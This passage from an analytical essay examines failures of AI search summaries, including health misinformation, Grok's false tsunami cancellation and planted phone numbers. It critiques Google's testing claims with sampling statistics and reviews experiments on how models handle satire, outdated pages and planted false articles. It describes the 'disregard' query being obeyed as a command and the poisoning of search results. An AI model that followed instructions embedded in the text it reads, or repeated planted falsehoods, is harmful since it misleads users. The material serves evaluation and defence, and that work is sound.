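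There is some evidence that errors like these have reached patients. The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* describes a survey that 62 organisations answered between August and October 2025. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies in AI Overviews on their own subject, and nearly one in ten (about six organisations) had evidence that such misinformation had affected their users. The forum did not publish that evidence, so the effects could range from a confused call to a helpline to a missed treatment.

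More detailed evidence would be hard to collect. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. To link a case of advanced liver disease to an AI answer, a doctor would have to ask why the patient missed an appointment, and the patient would have to remember a search from months before. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other charities in asking the British government for proper monitoring of how AI health information affects patient safety. Without such monitoring, the lack of confirmed injuries is weak evidence that few have occurred.

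### A tsunami warning

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. By 2:43 p.m. the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii (Businger, 2025). The centre expected waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours and advised urgent action. The state cancelled the last advisory and gave the all-clear the next day (Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency, *All Clear*, 2025).

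Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, repeatedly told users that the tsunami warning had been cancelled while it was still in force. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reported that Grok also cited sources incorrectly. Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) also describes Grok wrongly telling people that the alerts were off, while AI-generated videos of giant waves spread online. Grok's account replied to one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy."

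The evidence about Google is weaker. Social media users complained of similar errors in AI Overviews, and one critic called a summary "dangerously wrong". But Slashdot's *AI Tools Gave False Information About Tsunami Advisories* noted that this critic had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear. Google says it may withhold summaries on breaking news, and it may have done so for the same search without "+ai". The example shows that the system could write a false answer about the tsunami, but not that Google would have shown it to someone searching normally.

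Timing makes errors like this hard to verify. "The warning has been cancelled" was false on the afternoon of 29 July but would have been true soon afterwards, so a screenshot without a time proves little. The warning's status also depended on location. The National Weather Service had a separate centre for the mainland coast, and one of its messages that evening kept a warning in force for part of Alaska and referred readers elsewhere in the Pacific to the Hawaii-based centre. A system that mixed up the two centres' messages could give someone the status of a different coast.

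Grok's failure was a near miss. The danger passed without major damage, and neither The Star nor Beaty connects an injury to Grok's replies. Official alerts also reached people's phones directly, so they could check the chatbot's answers against them. But someone who has just received an alert has good reason to ask whether it still applies, and a false "cancelled" could send that person back to the harbour.

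### A false football career

American prosecutors have charged Daejon Love with wire fraud, alleging that he posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player to cheat women he met. ThinkAdvisor's *Fake NFL Player, Phony Advisor Charged With Swindling at Least 26 Women* (2026) reports that the women sent at least $1.3 million to invest, and that the FBI believes there are many more victims. An 18-year-old accomplice allegedly posed as his financial adviser. The investments did not exist, according to Fortune (2026). No court has convicted either of them.

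Investigators found that false online material about Love had influenced search results. When they searched his name in January, some results identified him as a 49ers player, according to Geebo's *The Romance Scam That Fooled Google and AI* (2026), which cites court documents. The American media outlet REVOLT describes an Instagram video in which Love displayed an AI overview that called him a San Francisco receiver. "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google," he said. The investigators' own searches make the screenshot much more credible, though he could have faked it.

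A search for a little-known person's name can easily run into a data void. Almost everything written about Love's football career would have come from Love or from people who believed him. The team lists its players but has no reason to publish a list of everyone else. A summary could therefore match its sources and still be false. A careful system would have to treat his absence from the official list as evidence against the claim, which is harder than repeating a sentence from a page.

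Search tools gave a false answer, and prosecutors allege large losses, but it is unknown how much the answer contributed to them. The women allegedly trusted a man they were in contact with, and some may have sent money without ever searching for him. The summary could still have helped him, because looking someone up is a standard precaution against romance fraud. To a woman who searched for him, the false answer would have seemed like independent confirmation.

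### Wrong telephone numbers

The link between a summary and a loss can be more direct in fraud involving telephone numbers. In August 2025 The Washington Post reported that a man with a question about a Royal Caribbean cruise had called a customer service number from an AI Overview. An impostor answered, and the man gave his card details and later found charges he had not made. Here an identifiable person was harmed after acting on the summary, although the evidence is his own account.

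Fraudsters were planting false customer service numbers in search results long before AI summaries existed. They publish their own number next to a well-known company's name and wait for a search system to pick it up. A list of links shows the reader which website a number comes from, but a summary may present the number as fact alongside the company's real name, with only a small link to the source.

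The phone number itself doesn't look suspicious. To check it, the caller would have to open the company's own site, which the summary seemed to make unnecessary. The person who answers can then reassure a caller who still has doubts.

A summary can also send people to the wrong place when no fraud is involved. Mind reported that an answer for people who hear voices directed them to Voice Collective, a service only for young people, through a link that led to ChildLine, a helpline for children. An adult who followed the link would probably lose only a few minutes, but for someone in a crisis, that delay and the failed attempt to get help could matter.

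### Conspicuous and inconspicuous errors

The advice to eat rocks was obviously wrong, but readers needed outside knowledge to doubt the liver test ranges or the cruise line's phone number. How obvious an error is depends partly on the reader. A dietitian who treats people with pancreatic cancer would probably have found the diet advice as strange as most people found the advice to eat rocks, but dietitians have little reason to search for it.

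A summary can mislead without an obviously false sentence. In *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, Mendès France (2026) looked at AI Overviews in France, where Google introduced them in July 2026. All 24 summaries he counted recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne, without any warning. In his example, the search was for a book on the disease, and the summary called Perronne's "a major work". According to Mendès France, Perronne promotes a theory of chronic Lyme disease that 24 medical societies reject, and the Paris public hospitals removed him as a head of department in 2020 over other remarks. A reader who checked that the book exists and is about Lyme disease would find nothing wrong.

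People found these errors in very different ways from how they found the joke answers. Charity staff searched for their own subjects, investigators looked up a suspect, and the cruise passenger noticed charges on his card. The MS Society found a summary that wrongly presented two separate forms of multiple sclerosis as stages of one disease, which could lead someone to pursue the wrong treatment or give up on treatment. The charity got the answer corrected by adding a page about that exact question to its website, but it had caught the error only by chance, according to the forum's report.

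Even people who recognise a subtle error have less reason to post it, because it isn't funny and is harder to explain. Anyone can see what is wrong in a screenshot about glue on pizza, but most readers would need a paragraph on sex, age and laboratory methods to see what is wrong with an ALT range.

That may partly explain why the health errors lasted longer. The rocks answer was gone about two weeks after the launch. The forum's report described the pancreatic cancer and liver answers in May 2025, and the Guardian could still report both the following January. The summaries may have changed in between, but according to the forum, Google had known about the problem since July.

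The known cases also depend on who was looking for errors. Britain has many charities devoted to single diseases, whose staff know the correct advice, and a forum collected their examples. A wrong answer about a disease without such a charity, or in a language few specialists search in, could last just as long without anyone recording it.

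## What Google said it tested, and why the failures got through

In its May 2024 post about the rocks and glue answers, Google wrote that it had tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on part of its live search traffic. It reported that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. Google said the odd answers were generally for queries that people rarely make, and that no test is quite like having millions of people use a feature.

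Nothing suggests that Google skipped these tests, but its descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge them.

| Google's claim | What it tells a reader | What Google left out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testers tried to provoke failures | What they tried, found and fixed |
| Samples of typical queries | Google looked at ordinary use | The sample size, the error rate and how raters judged an answer |
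| Tests on live traffic | The feature met real queries before launch | The share of traffic, the duration and how many answers anyone checked |
| Accuracy on a par with snippets | Google found no large gap between the two | The accuracy of either one |
| Policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries | Google found few answers that broke its content rules | How it looked, and how many answers were false but broke no rule |

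Google's internal draft *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an exhibit in the American government's antitrust case against the company, adds little. It repeats that Google tested the feature extensively through Search Labs, its programme for volunteers. According to a note at the top, staff adapted most of the text from an earlier explainer and approved press statements. Google may well have detailed test results, but this document was a draft of a public explanation and does not include them.

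### Accuracy on a par with snippets

Google's statement that the two features are equally accurate could be true even if both were poor. It would hold whether each was wrong 1% or 10% of the time, but 100 million AI Overviews would contain 1 million errors at the lower rate and 10 million at the higher.

Google designed AI Overviews for complex questions that used to take several searches. If engineers compared AI Overviews with featured snippets only on queries that already had a snippet, they would have left out many of those questions. An average also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong film date counts as much as wrong advice about a seizure.

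There is also some reason to doubt the raters' judgments. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023), Google's paper on the trial version of the feature, reported that human evaluators are more likely to trust fluent, conversational answers and less likely to catch errors in them, so Google limited how conversational the answers could be. AI Overviews still tend to read more fluently than snippets, and raters who judged accuracy mainly by reading, without looking up the facts, may have missed more errors in them than in snippets. Google hasn't explained how the raters judged accuracy.

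### One query in 7 million

Google's policy figure covers summaries that were "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", not all summaries with errors. A summary that says it is still 2024 is false but hardly harmful or obscene. The advice to eat rocks probably does count, but it is unclear whether a liver test range that misleads women would.

The figure probably describes the live feature rather than a test before launch, because Google gave it just after describing how it monitors feedback and external reports. Google did not say how it calculated the figure. If it divided reported violations by all queries that produced a summary, then every violation that nobody noticed counted as a success. If it ran an automatic classifier over all the summaries, the figure depends on the classifier's accuracy.

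Counting unique queries can also hide how many people saw a bad answer. Suppose 7 million different queries produce 70 million summaries, and only one of those queries gets a harmful answer. The rate is one in 7 million by query, but if people ran that query 100,000 times, one summary in 700 was harmful. Counting by query can also overstate how many people saw bad answers, because a harmful answer to a query only one person made counts as much as a harmful answer to a popular one.

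### What the 2023 trial had already shown

Google had about a year to catch such failures. In May 2023 it began a US trial of the Search Generative Experience (SGE), the forerunner of AI Overviews, for people who signed up. Venkatachary described tests much like those in the 2024 post: independent raters scored the output, analysts examined "broad, representative query sets", and red-teamers attacked the system. Google also ran focused studies of topics where it expected more problems.

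The same paper lists failures that the testers had already seen. SGE sometimes found a suitable page but misread its language slightly, enough to change the meaning. The paper also discusses data voids, for which SGE was supposed to show no summary. A year later, Google cited both problems when it explained what had gone wrong.

Later in 2023, Google's *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* described another weakness. SGE could seem to confirm a false premise in a query, even if the web pages themselves were reliable. "How many rocks should I eat each day" has such a premise, because it assumes that the right number is more than zero. Google was rolling out an update to help the model recognise such queries, and working on having models criticise and rewrite their own drafts on sensitive topics. The update evidently did not catch the rocks query, or the one in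 June 2024 about how much glue to put on pizza.

The trial also produced a public failure. In August 2023 a Bluesky user posted a featured snippet claiming that no African country begins with K. Futurism's *Google’s Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023) traced the snippet to a blog post about a conversation with ChatGPT. Futurism then put the question to SGE, which cited the same post, repeated the claim, and added, "The closest is Kenya, which starts with a 'K' sound."

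A bad source explains that answer but not the others Futurism got. SGE's list of North American countries beginning with M included El Salvador, Greenland and the United States, although it linked to reputable sites such as Wikipedia and the US Geological Survey. Its alphabetical list of European countries started with Hungary, and it included Kenya in a list of African countries beginning with B. It answered some similar questions well, including one about European countries beginning with G.

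*Flawed AI in Google Search Reportedly Misinforms about Geography*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, dates the error to 16 August 2023, nine months before the full launch. Google told Futurism that SGE was experimental and could reflect inaccuracies on the web. That was a reasonable answer for a trial, which is meant to find errors while few people are affected. But this kind of failure was easy to test for. Pairing each of the six inhabited continents with each of the 26 letters gives only 156 questions, all with known answers, and a program could have asked all of them after each change to the system. Google has not said whether it ran such a test.

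The episode also shows that the snippet was a weak benchmark. On the question about K, the snippet and the AI summary gave the same false answer from the same page, so a test comparing the two features would have rated them equal.

Volunteers in a trial may also ask different questions from the general public. People who sign up for experimental features are probably more curious about AI than the average user, and they know the features are unfinished. Google reported in 2024 that people with AI Overviews were asking longer and more complex questions, so the feature was changing the queries that its testers had to sample.

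### Why a random sample misses rare queries

Google's main defence has some mathematical support. Suppose a query makes up a share *s* of all searches. A search picked at random has probability 1 − *s* of being a different query, so a random sample of *n* searches has probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ of not including the query. The probability that the query appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

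If a query makes up one in 10 billion searches and Google tests a random sample of a million, the chance that the sample includes the query is about one in 10,000.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to *Debbie Weinstein's remarks at OMR Germany*, so even a query that accounts for one search in 10 billion is made about 500 times a year. The table uses her figure to show how the chance of catching a query changes with its popularity. The last column is for a test on 1% of Google's traffic for a day, or about 137 million searches.

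| Share of all searches | Searches a year | Chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 | In a sample of 1 million | In 1% of a day's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5 million | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 500 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.4% |

So it is quite believable that nobody at Google had seen the rocks answer before launch. Even the live-traffic test would probably have missed the query, and if it had come up, somebody would have had to read the summary to notice the problem.

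The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because testers did not need that exact query, only one whose best match on the web was a joke. The web has many satirical articles and forum jokes, and each could answer some question. Nobody has published the share of searches that match a joke best, but if it were one in 100,000, a random sample of a million searches would contain about ten. A sample that size can miss almost every individual rare query and still include many examples of the common types of rare query.

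### How many answers someone would have to check

A different calculation shows how many answers testers must check to support a claim like "fewer than one in 7 million". If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of finding no failures in *n* randomly chosen answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who find no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* if this probability is 5% or less, because a rate as high as *p* would then rarely have produced that result.

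If (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claimed failure rate of one in 7 million, testers need to check about 21 million answers without finding a failure. If they find one, they need about 33 million answers in all.

People can't check 21 million answers by hand. At one minute each, that would take 350,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 175 people. A program could check them, but only for failures it can recognise. If it catches only half of the failures, the number of answers needed doubles to 42 million.

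Software can spot obscene language fairly easily, but plausible but wrong dietary advice for pancreatic cancer is much harder to detect. A company can therefore have good evidence that obscene answers are extremely rare and hardly any evidence about how often its answers are false. This may be why Google could give a precise figure for policy violations and only a comparison for accuracy.

### Queries outside the test set

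Testers can also estimate how much traffic their test set leaves out. The method, Good-Turing estimation, needs only a count of the queries that occur exactly once.

Suppose a test set is a random sample of a million searches, and 400,000 of them are for queries that appear only once in the set. If you remove one search at random, there is a 40% chance that its query does not appear among the remaining 999,999. A user's next search is likewise a random search compared with about a million others, so about 40% of future traffic should be queries that are not in the test set.

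The share of searches that Google hasn't tested can never get close to zero. Weinstein said that 15% of each day's searches, or around 2 billion, have never been made before, so even a test set of every query in Google's history would leave them out.

A large random sample still gives a fair estimate of the error rate across all traffic, because it includes its share of rare and new queries. But if engineers fix the errors they found and then rerun the same test set, the higher score reflects only the queries they worked on, and the rest of the traffic may have improved much less. They need a fresh sample each time to measure progress.

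The estimate also counts every wording as a separate query. Many of the 15% must be new ways of asking old questions, and a system that answers one version well will usually answer the others well. In May 2025, however, "What year is it?" returned the right year when "is it 2025" did not.

### What changes after the test

All these calculations assume that the system being tested stays the same, but a search engine changes. Four kinds of change matter here. A bigger sample helps somewhat with one of them, variation between runs, but not with the other three.

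- **The web changes.** The June 2024 glue answer drew on news articles that did not exist when Google tested the feature. A query can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because somebody published a joke in between.
- **Answers vary between runs.** If a query goes wrong one time in ten, a tester who runs it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing amiss. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the error.
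- **Google changes the system.** A new model makes new mistakes, so 21 million clean answers from the old one no longer support a claim about the new one. Smaller changes count too. In November 2026, as Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, reported, Google began to show AI Overviews for definitions in full, without a click on "Show more". Text that few people used to see was now in front of everyone who looked up a word.
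- **Publicity makes rare queries common.** If 100,000 people tried the rocks query in a day once the screenshots had spread, its share of searches would have risen from perhaps one in 10 billion to about one in 137,000.

That last change means that even a rare failure can reach many people, because absurd answers attract an audience. In its May 2024 post, Google complained of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and it was right that these are not typical use. But people have always tried to break new products for fun, and red-teamers are supposed to find the failures that those people will find.

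### Two simple queries

The rare-query defence fits the rocks answer well but the wrong-year error badly. Google has not published how often people ask "is it 2025", but the question is short, the answer is certain and there are many reliable pages about it. When the error drew attention in May 2025, Google corrected it late on a Thursday, according to BusinessGhana's *Google fixes bug that led AI Overviews to say it’s now 2024* (2025). Google said only that it was working on an update to avoid such issues.

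Google says it makes improvements that help many similar queries rather than patching them one by one. TechRadar suspected a patch here because the corrected summary gave the year "according to the provided information", although the user had provided none. This is a guess based only on the wording. A related error about which year came next appeared the following January, so whatever Google did in May had not fixed all questions of this kind.

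A year later an even simpler query failed. On 22 May 2026 people who searched Google for "disregard" got an AI Overview that replied, "Understood. Message disregarded," instead of the definition that used to come first. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reports similar replies for "ignore", "stop" and "remember". A large blank space pushed the ordinary results, which included a good dictionary entry, down the page.

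The model probably treated queries such as "ignore" as commands. A language model receives both the company's instructions and the user's query as text, and has to distinguish the instructions from the material to work on. A lone verb can be read as either a word to look up or a command. Google's older dictionary box did not have this problem because it only had to find the entry. But Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reported that AI Overviews had replaced the usual definitions for these words.

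Many people blamed the redesign of Search that Google had announced three days before, but Google told MacRumors that the redesign was unrelated. According to PPC Land (2026), Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in a podcast the next month that Google had been expanding its definitions to many more words and languages, and that the system had misinterpreted "ignore" as a command.

Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) went up at 3:08 p.m. Eastern time, and by 3:13 the site had a statement from Google that a fix would "roll out soon". That same afternoon, "disregard" stopped producing an AI Overview, according to TechYes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026). News stories about the bug appeared at the top of the page instead, so the bad answer was gone for that one word, but people searching for it did not yet get a definition. Reid later said Google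 had found and fixed the bug. She did not say exactly when, or whether it had then tested the other verbs in the dictionary.

None of Google's explanations from 2024 excuses this failure. "Ignore" is an ordinary word, information about its meaning is plentiful, and no one had planted a joke. Google also didn't need to rely on a sample, because a company that extends a feature to a list of words can test every word on it. Even with a million words across many languages, a program could easily check that each reply contains a definition.

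Google might have done something like this and still missed the error. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) found that the words failed on some devices and accounts but not others, so a single run could have shown no error. The automatic checks may also have been designed to catch other kinds of problems. "Understood. Message disregarded" is not obscene or dangerous and makes no factual claim that could be checked, so a filter for policy violations would let it through.

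Reid's defence was that a broken definition does little harm, and that Google gives extra scrutiny before launch to what it calls "your money or your life" queries, such as those on health and finance. According to Search Engine Roundtable's notes on the interview, the discussion ended with the concession that things still slip through. The extra scrutiny is sensible, but it did not stop the pancreatic cancer and liver answers, which belonged to this category. The broken definition is in some ways more informative, because it reached the public even though the error would have been easy to check for and the right answer was in every dictionary.

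### Where each failure could have slipped through

A wrong answer can reach users in several ways. Testers may never have run the query, or they may have run it and got a good answer that day. A rater may have read the wrong answer and passed it, or an engineer may have recorded the error and the company launched anyway. Google's public statements rarely make clear which of these happened, so the last column of the table is inference.

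| Failure | What is known | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| African countries with K, 2023 | A trial user could get it, and Google commented on it | Google learned of it from outsiders; whether it then became a regular test is unknown |
| Eating rocks, 2024 | The query was very rare, and the copied joke had been online since 2021 | Nobody ran the query |
| Glue on pizza, May 2024 | The query was ordinary, and the joke was 11 years old | Unclear; testers may have seen a good answer to a slightly different wording |
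| Wrong year, 2025 | BGR described it in March, and it was back in the news in May | No regular check of the date, or a check that nobody acted on |
| "Ignore", 2026 | It followed an expansion of definitions | Nobody ran the full list of words, or the checks looked only for harmful text |

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that Google knew of the particular error and launched anyway, which would be the most serious possibility. Google did know about the general types of error, and said so in 2023. Launching a product with known types of error is normal, since every search engine has them. Whether it was reasonable here depends on how often the errors occurred and how much harm Google expected, and Google has not published either figure.

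### Tests that could narrow the gap

The simplest improvement is to sample data voids more heavily than their share of traffic. Suppose one search in 1,000 falls into a data void, and summaries there are wrong 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% elsewhere. A random sample of 10,000 searches would include about ten of these searches, and all ten would have a 60% chance of getting good answers. If testers instead take 5,000 queries from data voids and 5,000 from everything else, they should find about 250 errors in the first group.

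They can still work out the overall rate by weighting each group by its true share of traffic. In this example, data voids contribute 0.001 × 5%, or 0.005%, and the rest contributes about 0.01%, for a total of about 0.015%. A third of the errors come from a thousandth of the searches, so Google could remove them by withholding summaries on those few queries.

Google's focused studies in 2023 were a version of this, and so are the extra checks on health and money that Reid described. Neither account includes results for data voids. Google already scores the quality of pages, so it should be able to find voids easily by looking for queries where every page scores low. Some voids will be harder to find because they look well supplied, as happens when several news sites copy the same hoax.

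Testers could check how summaries handle satire by taking old articles from the Onion or the Beaverton, turning each headline into the question it appears to answer, and reading the summary that results. "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day" gives the rocks query almost word for word. A good test would also put copies of the articles on other sites without the satire labels, because Google's error came from the copy on ResFrac's website. A tester who had done this with a few hundred headlines in 2023 would have had a reasonable chance of finding the problem, though not necessarily the rocks example.

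Dates are even easier to test because a clock gives the right answer. Every hour, a program could submit questions about what year it is, whether it is Tuesday and which year comes next, in 50 wordings. It could also flag answers that contradict themselves, like the one about 2025 that Search Engine Land collected, without checking the date.

Regression tests should keep old errors from coming back. They work badly if engineers store only the exact query that failed, since two extra words were enough to bring back the next-year error in January 2026. Testers need to run a set of rewordings for each recorded failure, each several times. They also have to decide what counts as a pass. If the summary disappears, as it did for "disregard", the user no longer sees the bad answer but also doesn't get the definition they wanted.

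All these tests depend on someone having thought of the type of failure. Forecasting tries to partly avoid this by estimating how bad the worst answers will be in a much larger set of queries than anyone has run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the same query may get a good answer once and a bad one on another try. They call the chance of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability. It is tiny for most queries. The danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities are usually higher in a larger set.

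Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. With each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −2, so the factor is one half. The next values are −1 and −0.5, so the worst query in 10,000 should fail 10% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 32% of the time. The testers would have run only 1,000 queries, and perhaps none of them would have visibly failed on a single try.

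The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extends it. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, and most of them measured how likely a model was to reveal how to make dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they would lead a company to launch something it should not.

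This method could help with AI search summaries, but these experiments have not shown that it works on them. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times more queries than the test set, and forecasting a day of Google's traffic from a million tested searches would require a jump more than ten times larger. The method also needs an easy way to recognise a bad answer. Jones and colleagues could look for a keyword such as "bleach", but no keyword identifies an outdated tide table or a liver test range that applies only to men. And because the forecast relies on the ten worst queries, a test set with no satire in it may produce a smooth, reassuring line that doesn't reflect how the system handles satire.

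Above all, the method assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that data from a small public trial would not capture changes over time. The web pages a search engine draws on also change, so a forecast made in May 2024 could not have allowed for the glue articles of June. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously with each day's live queries. That would shorten the delay if the system had a way to detect false answers.

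## Experiments on how models read misleading and outdated pages

When a live summary goes wrong, outsiders usually can't tell what the model read, or what it would have written from different pages. In controlled experiments, researchers give a model a question and text they have chosen, change one thing about the text, and see whether the answer changes. None of these experiments tests AI Overviews, and many use small or old models, but they do show which kinds of page lead models to wrong answers.

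### Sarcasm and satire

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) cite news coverage of the rocks answer as a reason for their work. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved text. They retrieved Wikipedia passages for a standard set of questions and had language models rewrite the passages sarcastically. One version kept the facts, and another changed them, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it. Four models then answered each question from ten passages. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

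| Passages | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 8B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 50.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| All sarcastic but true | 45.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.0% |
| Some sarcastic and false, placed by hand | 41.4% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| Some sarcastic and false, ranked by the search system | 41.6% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 44.4% |

Sarcasm alone changed scores by at most 2 points, while the false passages lowered them by 2 to 6 points. It is still unclear whether the models recognised the sarcasm, because none of these conditions had false passages in a neutral tone. A model that loses five points to a sarcastic falsehood is partly recognising the sarcasm if it would have lost ten to a neutral one, but not if it would have lost five either way.

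Reichman and colleagues also tried labelling the sarcastic passages and telling the models to pay attention to tone. The smaller Llama improved in all four conditions, but the larger one got worse in all four, which contradicts their claim of improvement across models and sizes. Rewriting the passages in a neutral tone mostly helped the Llama models and did little for the Mistral ones, and it also removes the only clue that a writer is joking.

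Sarcasm is also easier to spot than the deadpan style of the Onion. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) uses actual news satire, but it tests whether models can explain the joke, not whether they notice it unprompted. When another model labeled the exaggerated sentences, the tested models got worse at identifying the satire's real target in 14 of 16 comparisons. They seem to have ignored the labeled sentences, even those that mentioned the real event.

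### What makes a page convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, the model read two paragraphs from real websites, one supporting each answer. The researchers tested each pair in both orders because order can sway a model's answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supports. The Llama 2 data covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. The other models included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

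Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Edits that made a paragraph look more relevant to the question, without adding any evidence, raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or lowered it. This is a problem for search because search engines also retrieve pages by relevance. If the model then judges pages mainly by relevance, it adds little protection against a page that matches the query but is wrong, such as the one about eating rocks.

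Those models were given no web addresses or dates, so they had little information for judging the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims attributed to different types of invented source, such as a government or a newspaper. The models largely preferred the same types, but repeating a claim from a less preferred source could reverse the preference. The same weakness might help a hoax that several sites have copied, like the one about Cwmbran's roundabouts.

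In a harder test, the models did their own searching. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small imitation webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The people, companies and court cases were all invented so the models could not answer from memory. Six OpenAI models each answered 587 questions ten times with normal search results. They then repeated this with one change, a false article written for each question and placed at the top of the first results page. All the true articles were still available, and the models could search and read almost without limit.

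GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 made about the same number of searches and page visits in both conditions, 6.45 and 6.61 on average, so it apparently did not investigate further when sources disagreed. The models also stayed confident. Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, so the questions were still answerable.

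Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that models trust the top result too much, but they did not test the false article in fifth place. The damage could therefore come from the article's position or simply from a plausible falsehood written to fit the question. The newest of the six models they tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and none belongs to the Gemini family that AI Overviews uses.

### Old pages next to new ones

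A walker's old blog post about the causeway to Pellow Island conflicts with a newer closure notice. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle this kind of conflict. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions, giving them the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

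In the comparison below, every model read seven passages, exactly one of which had the current answer. The other six were on related subjects but did not help. In the "one outdated" columns, a passage with the old answer replaced one of those six.

| Model | Right, none outdated | Right, one outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
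| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. A single outdated passage did much more harm than several unhelpful ones, probably because it looks like an answer to the question. When a search found only the outdated passage, the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than when it found neither the outdated nor the current version.

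The order of the passages mattered too, but the best order depended on the model. With seven passages, the larger Llama got 86.2% right when the newest came first and 73.2% when the oldest did. Qwen did better with the oldest first, getting 60.4% right compared with 37.9% with the newest first. Engineers who choose the best order for one model could therefore get worse answers if they keep that order for another.

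Filtering by date can remove current documents as well as outdated ones. In a mock search engine that ignored dates, an outdated document appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. When Ouyang and colleagues made the engine favour newer documents, these figures fell to 50% for outdated documents and 70% for current ones.

These outdated documents were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they looked almost identical to the current ones. Outdated pages on the web come from many sites. That could make conflicts between old and current pages easier to resolve, since a blog post and a council notice differ in more than their dates. It could also make them harder to resolve, since many pages have no reliable date.

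### When the pages do not contain an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google staff, defines when a system has enough information to answer a question. Context is sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, the copied Onion article was sufficient context for the question about eating rocks, since it gave a number. A system that declined only when its context was insufficient would still have answered.

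In one set of experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question when given no pages, but only 18.6% of questions when given them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because the pages made many questions answerable. But when the pages lacked enough information to answer a question, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. Declining in every such case would lose correct answers too, because the models got 35% to 62% of these questions right from memory, by inference or by luck.

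Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, separated the two kinds of question and tested 27 models, including recent ones. They saved the pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft as they stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 700 questions answerable from the saved pages and 300 about things documented only later. One of the 300 asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, to which the correct answer was 4. Gemma 4 31B responded well, pointing out that its text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would provide 0 points.

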